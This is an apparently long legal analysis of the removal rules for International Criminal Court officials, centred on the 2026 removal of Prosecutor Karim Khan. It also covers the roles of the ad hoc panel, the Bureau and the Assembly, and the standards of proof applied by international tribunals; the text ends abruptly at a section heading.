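José Bustani's case reached judges only after governments had voted to remove him. In a two-stage procedure, judges outside governments' control must test the evidence before governments can vote on removal.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, sets out a similar procedure to this one for removing the court's judges. But it requires no judicial finding to remove the Prosecutor, whose decisions are the most likely to anger a government.

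### Article 46, office by office

Article 46 of the ICC's *Rome Statute* sets the same grounds for removal from every senior office: serious misconduct, a serious breach of duty, or inability to do the job. Who decides on removal depends on the office. The numbers below assume 125 member states and 18 judges.

| Office | Who must first recommend removal | Who decides | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
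| Judge | Two-thirds of the other judges (12 of 17) | Assembly of States Parties | Two-thirds of all members (84) |
| Prosecutor | Nobody | Assembly of States Parties | Absolute majority (63) |
| Deputy Prosecutor | The Prosecutor | Assembly of States Parties | Absolute majority (63) |
| Registrar or Deputy Registrar | Nobody | The judges | Absolute majority (10) |

A judge stays in office if six of the other judges withhold their votes for removal. The Statute describes the judges' vote as only a recommendation, but Einarsen (2026) points out in *The Institutional Process against the Prosecutor* that the Assembly cannot act without it. A judge also stays in office if 42 states withhold their votes, because abstentions and absences count against the motion. The 82 states that voted to remove Karim Khan as Prosecutor in July 2026 would have been two short of removing a judge.

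The judges vote on removal and not just on the facts, so even this is not quite the two-stage procedure. A judge who clearly broke the rules could stay in office if colleagues thought removal too harsh.

States can remove a Deputy Prosecutor only if the Prosecutor recommends it. This protects deputies from governments, but it also lets a Prosecutor shield a loyal deputy. Two deputies now run the office until states elect Khan's successor. If the rule is read literally, nobody can remove them before then unless an acting head may make the recommendation.

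The judges elect the Registrar, who runs the court's administration, and ten of them can end the appointment without a vote by states. Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the court, considers the Registrar the only elected official who is more or less safe.

### Serious and less serious misconduct

Rule 24 of the court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence defines serious misconduct and serious breach of duty. As FIDH summarises the rule, misconduct is serious if it is incompatible with the duties of the office and causes, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the administration of justice, the court's internal functioning or its standing. Misconduct outside official duties must also be grave. A serious breach of duty means gross negligence or knowingly acting against the duties of the office, such as staying on a case despite knowing of a reason to withdraw.

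Article 47 covers less serious misconduct. An official can be reprimanded or fined for it but keeps the post. Rule 25 requires harm, or likely harm, to the same interests, but the harm need not be serious. Its examples, reproduced in a Japanese translation, *第4節 国際刑事裁判所の権能に影響しうる状況* (2005), include interfering with another senior official's work and repeatedly ignoring lawful requests from the judges who lead the court. Under the rule, the same conduct may still amount to serious misconduct.

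The difference is one of degree, so whoever classifies the conduct has a great deal of power. Harm to the court's standing is an especially loose test because it depends partly on publicity. A government could argue that conduct became serious once newspapers reported it, which is close to saying it had lost confidence in the official. But the government would still have to identify something the official did.

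### Why the Prosecutor has less protection

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted an early version of the Statute in 1994. According to its working group's commentary, the Prosecutor's office had to be independent, so states would elect the Prosecutor and a majority of states could remove him or her.

This makes sense if the drafters were worried about judges controlling the Prosecutor. They had deleted a clause that would have required the Prosecutor to consult the court's Presidency, a small group of its judges, about hiring staff. Some members also objected to letting the Presidency decide whether the Prosecutor was disqualified from a case. A prosecutor argues before the judges and appeals against their rulings, and might do so less boldly if they could remove her.

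The 1994 draft allowed two-thirds of a judge's colleagues to remove that judge, without a vote by states. Some members pointed to the unanimity rule at the International Court of Justice, but most thought it too stringent. The final Statute kept the two-thirds vote among colleagues and added a vote by states.

Between the 1994 draft and the Rome Statute, the Prosecutor's job changed more than the removal rule did. Schabas explains in *Lessons from the Karim Khan Affair and Proposals for Reform* that only states and the UN Security Council could start a case under the draft. The Rome Statute let the Prosecutor open investigations without either of them and set a single nine-year term. Governments now had a much stronger reason to want a particular Prosecutor gone, and a simple majority of them could still remove one. The commentary was written four years before the treaty, so it cannot show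 whether the delegates in Rome considered this.

Einarsen argues that the Prosecutor should have at least a judge's protection, because the post matters more than that of any single judge. The post's importance also supports giving the Prosecutor less protection, since a bad Prosecutor affects every investigation, while one bad judge among 18 can do limited damage. That risk justifies quick removal once misconduct has been proved, but it does not justify letting governments decide whether it has been.

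### The amendments of December 2025

The older rules included little about how to investigate an elected official. The Independent Oversight Mechanism (IOM), the court's internal investigative body, examined complaints and sent its findings to the Assembly. Jimenez Martinez notes in *Strengthening Internal Accountability at the International Criminal Court?* that the accused could present evidence but had no explicit right to see the final investigation report.

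On 5 December 2025 the Assembly rewrote these rules. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, lists the amendments among the resolutions that states adopted by consensus. The Khan investigation was already under way, and the Bureau had decided on 4 June 2025 to appoint a panel of three external judges for it, according to the Assembly of States Parties (2025). The new rules therefore partly formalized what the Bureau was already doing.

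The procedure starts with an investigation, normally by the Independent Oversight Mechanism (IOM). An outside investigator can take over where "strictly necessary", which the IOM's amended mandate explains as an actual or perceived conflict of interest, or a lack of resources.

An ad hoc panel then reads the investigation report and advises whether the facts in the report amount to serious misconduct, less serious misconduct or no misconduct. The Assembly's President and two Vice-Presidents appoint its members. For future cases, they will choose from a roster of judges, prosecutors and other experts with experience of misconduct cases. The panel does not gather evidence or propose a penalty, and its advice is not binding.

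The case then goes to the Bureau. The official receives the panel's report, the investigation report and the evidence behind it, and may respond to the allegations, present evidence and name witnesses. The decision-makers may also take "any further steps necessary to ensure procedural fairness". Laucci (2026), in an earlier post on the case, found the scope of this clause unclear.

If the Bureau refers the case, all member states receive the two reports, the evidence and the Bureau's recommendation. *Removing the ICC Prosecutor?* (Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev, 2026) stresses that the Bureau must also give its legal reasons if it disagrees with the panel. The paper argues that the Prosecutor should also be able to address the whole Assembly, because a hearing before the Bureau reaches only 21 of the 125 governments that will vote. The Assembly then votes by secret ballot, and a removal takes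 effect immediately.

Assembly Rule 81 lets the Bureau suspend the Prosecutor while the case is pending if the allegations are of a "sufficiently serious nature". The rule applies when the panel advises that the misconduct was serious. Rule 82, which covers the other cases, does not mention suspension. In the second part of his article, Einarsen concludes that the Bureau probably had no right to suspend Khan. The counterargument is that Rule 28 of the Rules of Procedure and Evidence also provides for suspension, regardless of the panel's advice.

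Jimenez Martinez thinks the new rules are fairer than the old ones but criticises their timing, because it was unclear which version applied to Khan. The Statute bars retroactive amendments that harm a person under investigation. He suggests that this did not prevent the new rules from applying to Khan, because they gave the accused more rights. They did give the accused more access to the evidence, but they also gave the Bureau the power to overrule the panel, which is less obviously a gain for the accused.

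### Recommending removal against the panel's advice

Two rules of the Assembly govern what the Bureau may do once it has the panel's advice. The table follows FIDH's reading of them.

| Panel's advice | Bureau finds serious misconduct | Bureau finds less serious misconduct or none |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misconduct (Rule 81) | The Assembly votes, and the Bureau recommends following the advice | The case still goes to the Assembly, with the Bureau's reasons for disagreeing |
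| Less serious misconduct or none (Rule 82) | The Assembly votes, and the Bureau recommends removal against the advice | The Bureau imposes a lesser measure or closes the case |

The Bureau therefore cannot protect the Prosecutor by dropping a case in which the panel has advised that the misconduct was serious, but if it wants the Prosecutor removed, it can proceed whatever the panel advises.

Laucci disputes this second power. He argues that Rule 81 lets the President bring a case to the Bureau only after the panel has advised that the misconduct was serious. On his reading, the Rules of Procedure and Evidence, which rank above the Assembly's own rules, let the Bureau reclassify less serious misconduct as serious but do not let it find misconduct where the panel found none.

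The text contradicts Laucci's view. Under Rule 82, the President must convene the Bureau when the panel advises that the facts "establish no misconduct or breach of duty", and the Bureau may recommend removal "in disagreement with the advice of the ad hoc panel". Laucci sees a conflict between the two rules, but they seem to deal with different kinds of advice. The higher-ranking rules don't clearly forbid a recommendation against the panel's advice either. Under Rule 30(5), a case moves towards removal whenever the decision-maker finds serious misconduct, whatever the panel advised.

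Einarsen dislikes the result as much as Laucci does but accepts that the Bureau had a formal legal basis. He calls Rule 82 a "back door" to removal and thinks independent experts may hesitate to serve on future panels. The only restraint on the Bureau is its duty to give reasons, and this restraint is weak because no judge checks the reasons before the vote.

### One vote or two

Several lawyers argue that the Assembly must vote twice. The first vote, on whether the Prosecutor committed serious misconduct, would need two-thirds of those present and voting, and the second, on removal, would need 63 votes. Opinio Juris' *The Bureau Cannot Bind the ASP to a Finding of Serious Misconduct* (2026) bases this argument on Rule 29(6), which provides for a decision-maker that finds serious misconduct "but decides not to remove the elected official". On this reading, the Assembly must also make the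 finding, because only the Assembly can remove a Prosecutor.

FIDH describes a single vote by the Assembly, held after the Bureau has found serious misconduct and referred the case. On its account, the Bureau must still impose a lesser penalty if the Assembly votes against removal, so the Assembly cannot clear the Prosecutor of misconduct.

Whether the Assembly holds one ballot or two can affect the outcome. If 120 states vote yes or no, a finding of misconduct needs 80 votes, 17 more than removal does. The finding needs more votes than removal whenever at least 95 states vote yes or no. Rule 29(6) suggests that the Assembly has to make the finding itself, but it is less clear that this takes two ballots, since one motion could contain both the finding and the removal.

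### Earlier attempts at removal

Khan is the first Prosecutor the Assembly has removed. Complaints are confidential, so nobody outside the court can count earlier removal attempts. Schabas knows of a failed attempt to remove a judge only because he was the judge's lawyer.

A complaint against the first Prosecutor became public because the employee who made it lost his job and went to the ILO tribunal, which ruled in 2008 that the dismissal was wrongful. ICC judges screened complaints at the time, and three of them had rejected this one as unfounded. The tribunal's judgment concerned the dismissal and did not establish that the alleged misconduct had happened, although Laucci presents the case as one in which a court established a breach and diplomats covered it up.

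Laucci also complains that the Assembly took no action against the third Registrar after, by his account, the tribunal found an abuse of authority. States could not have removed the Registrar, because Article 46 gives that decision to the judges.

At least one official has received a lesser penalty than removal. A 2024 French-language record of the Assembly of States Parties mentions investigation papers in a case of serious misconduct and a letter from the court's Presidency about a disciplinary measure against an unnamed elected official. Some delegations took this as a sign that the existing system worked and asked why anyone wanted to change it.

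### A binding finding before the vote

In August 2026 Schabas proposed that a judicial body, perhaps a panel of the court's former judges, should decide instead of governments whether the Prosecutor had committed serious misconduct or a serious breach of duty. The Assembly could vote on removal only if that body found that the Prosecutor had. Using former judges would also address the concern behind the 1994 draft, because the Prosecutor would no longer be appearing before them.

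Laucci's proposal of September 2026 is similar. A disciplinary committee would hear both sides, an acquittal would end the case, and after a finding of guilt states would choose only the penalty. He notes that outside experts who reviewed the court in 2020 had already recommended this in their Recommendation 109. The December 2025 amendments carried out only Recommendation 108, on ad hoc panels, and by his account states had still not acted on Recommendation 109.

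FIDH replies to such criticism that the panel was only meant to advise. States had considered panels that would supervise the IOM or replace it, but chose a weaker kind. According to another record of the Assembly of States Parties, they did so because some states feared that supervisory panels would undermine the IOM's independence. The court's elected officials had proposed those panels, and states had reason to be wary of a design that came from people who could themselves be investigated.

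FIDH also compares the panel to the board that advises on discipline for ordinary staff, whose advice the Prosecutor and the Registrar often reject. The comparison is weakened by the fact that staff members can take their case to the ILO tribunal afterwards, while FIDH itself calls it unsettled whether a removed Prosecutor can. According to the Assembly of States Parties, the IOM asked states in March 2023 to consider what would happen if a tribunal overruled an Assembly decision to remove someone. If no court can review the vote, the panel's advice beforehand is the only independent legal assessment the Prosecutor gets.

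The reply shows that the Bureau did not break a promise by disagreeing with the panel, but not that an advisory panel is enough. Schabas has the better argument on that point. His proposal would prevent governments from using misconduct as a pretext to remove a Prosecutor over an unwelcome arrest warrant, though they could still vote against removing a Prosecutor whom the judges had found guilty.

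States could adopt the proposal without amending the Rome Statute. The ICC's *Rules of Procedure and Evidence* (2000) are subordinate to the Statute, so the Assembly would have to keep the final vote. But under Article 46, the Rules determine how someone "is found to have committed" serious misconduct, and they could assign that finding to judges.

Schabas also wants the Prosecutor and several deputies to make major decisions by majority vote. A government would then gain less by removing one person.

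He urges states to change the removal rules before they elect the next Prosecutor, while nobody knows whom the rules will protect. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the Assembly, or 84 states. Since 82 members voted to remove Khan and 43 did not, at least 41 of those 82 would have to support it.

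## The removal of Prosecutor Karim Khan in 2026

On 24 July 2026, 82 governments voted to remove Karim Khan as Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, 13 voted against and 15 abstained. The case began with an allegation about his conduct towards a junior colleague. Khan denies all wrongdoing. In March, three outside judges had advised unanimously that the investigation did not establish misconduct.

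The investigators' report, the judges' advice and the Bureau's reasons are confidential. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from documents leaked to journalists, so it matters which parts of the account are based on official statements.

### Nineteen months to a report

On 3 May 2024 a third party reported the allegation to the court's Independent Oversight Mechanism. The alleged victim declined to make a formal complaint and would neither confirm nor deny the account, so the mechanism decided that no investigation was necessary at that stage. On 20 May Khan's office applied for arrest warrants against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The allegation became public on 24 October. Four days later Khan asked the mechanism to open an immediate investigation.

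Laucci blames the mechanism for much of what followed. Its mandate made it the only body that could investigate elected officials, and he argues it did not need a formal complaint to begin. He suspects it feared a legal challenge because the court had never written the mandate into its internal rules. The court's bar association, whose president was then Karim Khan, had pointed out this gap in 2018. A simpler explanation is that investigators can do little with an allegation that the alleged victim won't confirm.

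In early November the mechanism told the Bureau that it would not object to an outside investigation if the alleged victim wanted one. The Assembly's President, Päivi Kaukoranta, announced on 11 November that she was seeking one, and the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services took on the investigation. On 21 November the court's judges issued the two warrants.

Khan stayed in post for the first six months of the investigation. In May 2025 he took leave until it ended, and his two deputies took over the office. *Process on trial* (Mwende, 2026) reports that the UN investigators interviewed Khan, the complainant and other witnesses and gathered more than 5,000 pages of material. The Assembly's Presidency received the investigators' 150-page report on 11 December 2025.

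| Event | Official statements | Leaks and unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| UN report, 11 December 2025 | The Presidency received it | Investigators found a "factual basis" for the complaint |
| Panel's advice, 9 March 2026 | The Presidency received it | The judges found no misconduct established |
| Bureau vote, 1 April 2026 | No result published | 15 for continuing, 4 against, 2 abstentions |
| Bureau decision, 8 June 2026 | Suspension and referral to the Assembly, by qualified majority | 14 votes in favour; a finding of an inappropriate relationship |
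| Assembly vote, 24 July 2026 | Serious misconduct, serious breach of duty and removal, by 82 votes | Not needed for the result |

Kaukoranta announced only the 82 votes in favour. The figures for votes against and abstentions come from *The Future of the Int'l Criminal Court*, an article in the online law journal Just Security. If these figures are right, the other 15 of the 125 members did not vote.

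### The three judges

According to Mwende, the ad hoc panel consisted of the judges Paul Lemmens of Belgium, Seymour Panton of Jamaica and Leona Theron of South Africa's Constitutional Court. Their job was to classify the facts in the UN report, not to find new ones.

They reviewed the material for nearly three months. Mwende quotes their unanimous opinion that the UN investigators' findings "do not establish misconduct or breach of duty". According to press accounts of the confidential text, they required proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard that the ILO Administrative Tribunal applies in disciplinary cases. Lemmens reportedly wrote in a separate opinion that he seriously doubted the evidence could ever meet that standard, because the accounts contradicted each other and nobody had witnessed the alleged acts.

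FIDH cites press reports that the judges declined to say definitively whether Khan had committed the alleged misconduct, because too many facts were still disputed. They reportedly called any attempt to assess the findings "almost destined for fruitlessness".

That outcome is strange because the panel was supposed to receive established facts and classify them. Al-Monitor's *Prosecutor Khan's suspension prolongs International Criminal Court's woes* (2026) reports that Reuters saw a summary of the UN report, in which the investigators said that witness accounts "lend support to her claims", which falls short of saying that the events took place. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, argued that the investigators had shirked their duty to make findings and left the panel "to rule on a void".

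Khan's lead counsel, Sareta Ashraph, also thinks the investigators reached no firm conclusion on the sexual misconduct allegation, but she draws the opposite conclusion from this. She says the summary the Bureau gave to governments drew on a general overview in the report rather than its findings section, and so made the case against Khan look stronger than it was. Someone then leaked the summary. By July the other member states no longer had to rely on it, because they had the full report and the evidence.

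Khan's lawyers asked in July 2025 for judges to hear the evidence. That November James Eadie, a leading British barrister, advised the Bureau in writing that investigators should only collect evidence, and that a panel of judges should then hold an oral hearing and test the witnesses by cross-examination or a similar method. Khan's lawyers had instructed Eadie, but he identified the weakness in the process that later caused the trouble. The investigators apparently collected evidence without resolving the main disputes, and no judge ever heard a witness.

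### Where the judges and the governments parted

The two sides disagreed about whether the written record proved any misconduct, and the Bureau was willing to settle factual disputes that the panel had left open. They did not appear to disagree about what serious misconduct means. The definition in the court's rules covers non-consensual sexual contact by a Prosecutor with a subordinate.

The Bureau reached its view from the UN report, the underlying evidence, the panel's advice and written submissions. The main additions to what the panel's judges had seen were submissions made to the Bureau in May 2026 by the complainant and by Khan, who had already made submissions to the panel. Just Security's *Before the Assembly*, written before the July vote, defends the Bureau partly by arguing that the panel could not assess credibility because it had not heard any witnesses. But the Bureau's diplomats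 were reading the same papers, so this argument also implies that they were badly placed to find against Khan.

The Bureau could still have been right. It may have required less proof than the judges did, or found the submissions made in May convincing. It gave no reasons in its public announcement, so outsiders cannot tell which explains the disagreement.

### The Bureau's votes in April and June

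On 1 April 2026 the Bureau voted 15 to four, with two abstentions, to continue the case, according to a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources and carried by The Express Tribune (2026). In a reported list of votes given by Laucci, Kenya, Senegal, Sierra Leone and South Africa voted no, while Uganda and Bosnia and Herzegovina abstained. The 15 in favour were eight European states, four South American states, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand. If the list is accurate, no African member of the Bureau supported continuing.

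Laucci later described this vote as the decision to begin removal, but other accounts describe it as a preliminary step. Middle East Eye's *ICC governing bureau to pursue case against Karim Khan despite judges' ruling* reports that the Bureau was still drafting its letter to Khan, that he would have 30 days to answer, and that a final determination would follow in June. Later events fit these accounts better than Laucci's.

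On 8 June the Bureau referred the case to the Assembly and immediately suspended Khan. One diplomat told Reuters that 14 states had voted for the finding of serious misconduct. That would be exactly two-thirds of the 21 members, and one fewer than in April.

Khan had been away for more than a year by then, so the suspension changed little in the daily running of his office, but it did stop him from coming back. He had promised to stay away only until the UN investigation ended, which happened in December, and the judges' advice gave him an argument for returning. On 19 June the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, also temporarily suspended him from practice.

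### Whether the Bureau changed the charge

The original complaint alleged non-consensual sexual contact. Other staff alleged that Khan had retaliated against people who reported it. According to Einarsen, who relies on press reports and another lawyer's article, the Bureau dropped the complainant's allegations and recommended removal for a consensual but unequal relationship. He says nobody had investigated that version, and the complainant had never put it forward. Khan denies any sexual relationship.

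Documents seen by Reuters support part of this. Country News' *ICC prosecutor ousted over sexual misconduct allegation* republishes the Reuters report that the Bureau found Khan had an "inappropriate sexual relationship" with a junior lawyer at the court. But "consensual" may be the wrong word for the finding. *Before the Assembly*, which also draws on public reporting, describes it as a relationship that could not be meaningfully consensual because of the difference in power. On that account, the Bureau was describing conduct the UN had already investigated, and a disciplinary case has no formal charges to amend.

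The reports are therefore probably right that the Bureau relied on a different description of the events, but calling this a wholly new accusation goes too far. Someone deciding a disputed case may conclude that neither side's account is accurate. Such a finding can still be unfair if the accused had no chance to answer it. Denying a relationship may call for different evidence than denying an assault, such as messages or testimony about how two people behaved over several months. The letter Khan received after the April vote would show whether he had that chance, but it is not public. Middle East Eye reported at the time that it was unclear which misconduct the majority had in mind.

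In the Assembly's announcement, Kaukoranta described the case as a workplace complaint of prohibited conduct against a subordinate, but didn't say what the Assembly believed Khan had done or whether its finding included retaliation. The announcement therefore shows future Prosecutors that such a complaint may end in removal, but not which conduct was serious enough to warrant it.

### The session in New York

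The Assembly met at UN headquarters, reportedly because all its members have missions there. Khan could not attend because United States sanctions barred him from the country, and in any case the Assembly had closed the discussion to everyone except member states.

Khan's lawyer, Tayab Ali, said after the vote that Khan had been excluded and not permitted to make submissions, according to JURIST. Even if that was true of the session itself, the delegates had Khan's earlier written submissions. Kaukoranta listed them among the documents on which the Assembly based its decision, according to the transcript of the closing meeting in the United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official*. Before the session, *Before the Assembly* argued that the Rome Statute entitles a Prosecutor to present a defence but not to choose the forum. It still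 recommended letting Khan speak or circulate a statement, because a refusal would give him another argument in court. The Assembly could easily have heard him by video.

The states also had limited time to review the evidence. The Bureau referred the case 46 days before the vote, which gave them about half the time the three judges had spent on it, and foreign ministries had other work to do during that period.

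Unpaid dues mattered less than they had in the vote on José Bustani. According to the United Nations transcript of the opening meeting, 11 states faced losing their votes. The Bureau had recommended restoring voting rights to any that asked, and the Assembly agreed without objection. Seven states benefited, including Chad, Gabon and Venezuela. Granting a waiver to every state that asks is fairer than having states rush to pay in the last hours, because it avoids suspicion about who lent them the money.

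### One vote

Before the session, lawyers had disagreed about whether the Assembly had to vote first on misconduct and then on removal. It almost certainly voted only once, although a little doubt remains because the session was closed. Kaukoranta announced one decision, by a majority of 82, that Khan had committed serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty and that he was removed. The transcript of this announcement is machine-made, but ABA Journal's *Top prosecutor for International Criminal Court ousted following sexual misconduct investigation* quotes a statement with the same content that refers to "a decision, by secret ballot". Two ballots would probably have produced two totals, and nobody has reported a second.

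The Bureau had planned two votes. *Before the Assembly* reports that a March 2026 procedures paper provided for both, and that the Bureau merged them in June. Khan's lawyers say they were not notified. The timing invites suspicion because the Bureau knew by then that three judges had found the misconduct unproven, and a separate vote on misconduct would have put that question to governments on its own.

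The legal case for two votes depends partly on the Assembly's Rule 63, which requires a two-thirds majority on matters of substance. *Before the Assembly* replies that the rule applies only where the Rome Statute does not provide otherwise, and that the Statute sets an absolute majority for removing a Prosecutor. On its reading, a vote to remove must include a finding that the grounds exist. The argument is good on the size of the majority but weaker on the number of ballots, because the court's rules expressly allow for a finding of serious misconduct that does not lead to removal.

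The choice of a single ballot probably did not change the outcome. With 95 states voting yes or no, a separate finding of misconduct would have needed 64 votes. If the 13 opponents and 15 abstainers had voted the same way on misconduct, the finding would have failed only if at least 19 of the 82 supporters had voted no, or 57 had abstained. Still, some governments may have thought the misconduct unproven but Khan's position untenable, and a single ballot let them vote yes without disclosing their doubts about the misconduct.

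### The dispute over motive

Critics believe that anger over the Israeli warrants affected the outcome. *The ASP's Vote to Remove ICC Chief Prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026), a statement by the IADL, an international association of lawyers, calls the removal a nail in the coffin of international justice. Before the vote, the association said the Bureau's decision appeared to serve the interests of the United States and Israel, neither of which belongs to the court. Schabas writes that some governments on the Bureau were angry about the Netanyahu warrant and that this was "surely" a factor.

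The court was under outside pressure. The United States had sanctioned Khan, his deputies and several judges, and on 13 July, 11 days before the vote, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to dismantle the court "brick by brick". Khan's team also says that the British politician David Cameron and the American senator Lindsey Graham threatened him.

Some of Khan's supporters say that Israel or its allies invented the complaint. No public evidence supports this. The dates don't fit it well either, because the first report reached the court before Khan applied for the warrants. Someone could have known that the applications were coming, but that would explain only the complaint's timing, not its content. FIDH cites press reports that private intelligence firms in London spent months looking for links between the complainant and Israel and found none. Dutch police are investigating the firms'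 operation.

The other accusation, that governments voted as they did because of the warrants, is harder to dismiss. *The Future of the Int'l Criminal Court* finds no evidence that Khan's cases drove the result. But a secret ballot in a closed room leaves hardly any evidence of motive, so the lack of evidence proves little. The Assembly's decision states that the proceedings were unrelated to the court's investigations, but Schabas rightly says that nobody can verify this.

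The warrants alone probably did not decide the outcome. Removal needed 63 votes and 82 governments voted for it, so at least 20 of them would have had to vote yes because of the warrants and otherwise have withheld their support. Einarsen connects the case to American pressure and to Western states' security ties with Washington. But the court has only about 45 European and other Western members, so more than 30 of the votes for removal must have come from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. Governments there can face American pressure too, but many of them have openly criticized Israel. Palestine is itself a member of the court, and its mission to the Netherlands said that the vote was "not a political proxy vote on any Situation before the ICC".

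Removing Khan did not cancel the warrants, which only the judges can withdraw. It left two deputies, both under American sanctions, in charge of the office. A government hoping to protect Israeli officials could still have gained something, because the Prosecutor decides whether to seek further warrants. The Vibes' *What's next for Karim Khan after ICC ouster?* (2026) reports that the office had been considering applications against two more Israeli ministers, Bezalel Smotrich and Itamar Ben Gvir.

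Schabas, a critic of the procedure, accepts that some governments simply found Khan's explanations inadequate, and says that a television interview with the complainant, broadcast days before the vote, confirmed their view. Governments could take the interview into account without telling anyone, whereas a panel of judges would have had to ignore it or let Khan's lawyers question the complainant about it.

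### Fitness for office

The fullest defence of the Assembly is *Before the Assembly*, whose authors disclose long-standing ties to the court. It treats removal as a judgment about the court's ability to function and compares the vote to an impeachment. It argues that states should consider the whole record, including the effects on staff and Khan's behaviour since the allegations became public. According to the article, Khan gave no public assurance that staff who helped the investigators would be safe from reprisals, and his supporters attacked the motives of the Bureau and of campaign groups whose help the prosecutor's office needs.

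Some of this is directly relevant to whether he could still do the job. The office asks victims of sexual violence to trust it with their testimony, and some of Khan's staff said publicly that they feared retaliation if he returned.

But the argument comes close to relying on loss of confidence, which is not a ground for removal under the Rome Statute. It counts Khan's absence against him, although the Bureau had suspended him and his professional suspension followed the same accusations. If absence and controversy were enough to make a Prosecutor unfit, governments could suspend her and then cite the suspension as a reason to remove her. The Assembly's announced decision relied on two of the grounds in the Statute and did not openly adopt this reasoning. It is unknown whether some delegates voted on fitness anyway.

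Defenders of the result agree with its critics that the Assembly improvised the procedure and that the court needs an independent body, set up in advance, to decide such cases. In April, the *Statement by the International Criminal Court Committee* (2026) from ABILA, the American branch of an association of international lawyers, had already said that the handling of the allegations undermined confidence in the court.

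### A challenge at the ILO tribunal

After the vote Ali promised to contest the decision "through all available legal mechanisms". The most likely venue is the ILO Administrative Tribunal. On 2 September 2026 Laucci wrote that Khan might still decide to appeal, and no filing was publicly known by then. The tribunal's Statute gives complainants 90 days from notice of the final decision. If that period ran from the day of the vote, it ended on 22 October. The tribunal publishes its judgments but not the complaints it receives, so a complaint could be pending in December 2026 without the public knowing.

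It is uncertain whether the tribunal has jurisdiction over a challenge by Khan. The court's staff rules let only staff bring cases to the tribunal, and elected officials are not staff. *The Future of the Int'l Criminal Court* concludes that none of the court's governing texts gives Khan a way to challenge his removal. But FIDH notes that the tribunal has heard cases from the court's judges about their terms of appointment, and that it once left open whether a Prosecutor could invoke the removal articles before it. The tribunal also took Bustani's case over his organisation's objections, which suggests that it is reluctant to leave a dismissed official without a judge to hear the case.

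Abdul Koroma, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, thought an appeal had considerable prospects. He urged the Bureau to accept the panel's conclusion in a legal opinion that went to member states while the Bureau was still considering the case, according to a Middle East Eye article republished by the Lemkin Institute. Khan could tell the tribunal that three judges had applied the tribunal's own standard of proof and found the evidence insufficient.

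Khan would have a harder case than Bustani in other respects. The chemical weapons organisation gave no reason for removing Bustani beyond lack of confidence, and it held no investigation. The Assembly cited grounds listed in its treaty, after an outside inquiry and several rounds of submissions. The tribunal would have to decide whether that was enough when no impartial body had established the facts, a question it did not have to answer in detail in Bustani's case.

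An appeal does not suspend the removal. Khan's term was due to run until 2030, so a ruling within two years would leave him time to serve, but he could return only if the post were still vacant or the tribunal were willing to displace a successor. By early September, states had not announced when they would elect one. Once they do, Khan could realistically expect only money, as in Bustani's case.

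## Who should find the facts, and how strong the proof must be

The three judges on the ICC's ad hoc panel and the majority of the Bureau read largely the same file on Karim Khan but disagreed about whether it proved misconduct. Both could have read it correctly, because the same evidence can meet one standard of proof and fail another. If the evidence makes it 85% likely that an official did what a complainant alleges, a decision-maker who requires the allegation to be highly probable will remove the official, but one who requires proof beyond reasonable doubt will not. International tribunals differ on which of these standards they apply to dismissals, so the outcome can depend on which tribunal the organisation had already joined.

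### The ILO tribunal's rule

The ILO Administrative Tribunal requires an organisation to prove each element of misconduct, and every essential fact, beyond reasonable doubt before it disciplines anyone. Critics object that this is the standard of a criminal trial. In Judgment 4362, quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Standard of Proof in ICC Disciplinary Proceedings*, the tribunal's judges called that objection "fundamentally unproductive". They reasoned that a dismissal can ruin an international civil servant's career and reputation, so showing that misconduct was likely is not enough. They added that the standard should not be "an insuperable barrier" to disciplining staff.

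The ILO judges did not express the standard of proof as a percentage. A Council of Europe document on evidence describes proof beyond reasonable doubt as leaving only one logical explanation of the facts. By that definition, an organisation could almost never prove what happened between two people alone in a room. The judges' remark about barriers suggests they mean a less strict standard.

Tribunals ask whether the person or body that first decided the facts could properly have found guilt beyond reasonable doubt; they don't reweigh the evidence themselves. This gives organisations some latitude, provided they can show that they applied the right test. The European Patent Office dismissed a staff union leader in January 2016 and cut her pension by 20%, partly over alleged harassment of staff, according to Kluwer Patent Blog (2018). The tribunal set the dismissal aside because the office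 had not shown that it judged the evidence by the required standard.

In early 2026 the tribunal did the same for an employee whom the International Telecommunication Union had dismissed for sexual harassment. The union's internal appeal board had mentioned two different standards of proof and admitted some doubts about the evidence, but never said which standard it was using or whether the doubts mattered. The judges sent the case back and declined to examine the evidence themselves. If they did that for a dismissed head, the governments that had voted for the dismissal would again decide the facts.

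### The UN tribunal's lower standard

The UN Appeals Tribunal, which hears disputes between the UN and its staff, refused to follow the ILO tribunal in *Molari v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2011). The case concerned a procurement specialist in Copenhagen who had claimed tax refunds on groceries. Her receipts covered 42 purchases on seven days, of which 39 were each made with a different bank card. On one day, nine cards were used to buy 19 litres of milk from seven brands. She said that friends and family had shopped for her, but she never named them.

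The UN judges held that where dismissal is possible, the employer must prove misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the facts are "highly probable". They explained briefly that disciplinary cases are not criminal and that "liberty is not at stake". That is true, but the ILO judges are concerned about careers and reputations, which a dismissal can also destroy. The UN judges also did not need a new standard to decide this case, because they thought the evidence would meet any standard. The judgment therefore gives little idea of how the standard works in a close case.

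Sports arbitrators use another intermediate standard, called comfortable satisfaction. In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Dirk de Ridder v. ISAF* (2014), the arbitrators said that the standard stays the same for every charge, but that a more serious charge needs more cogent evidence. Under this approach, proving that a head committed assault would take stronger evidence than proving that one padded expenses.

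A suspension needs less proof than a dismissal, because full proof isn't available while an investigation is under way and a suspended official can still return. In the Latvian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union required only "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct. This lower standard is fair only if the suspension is short enough to leave the official a substantial part of the term to serve.

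### An illustration of the errors

The numbers in this example are invented. Real error rates are unavailable because outsiders cannot know which accused officials were guilty.

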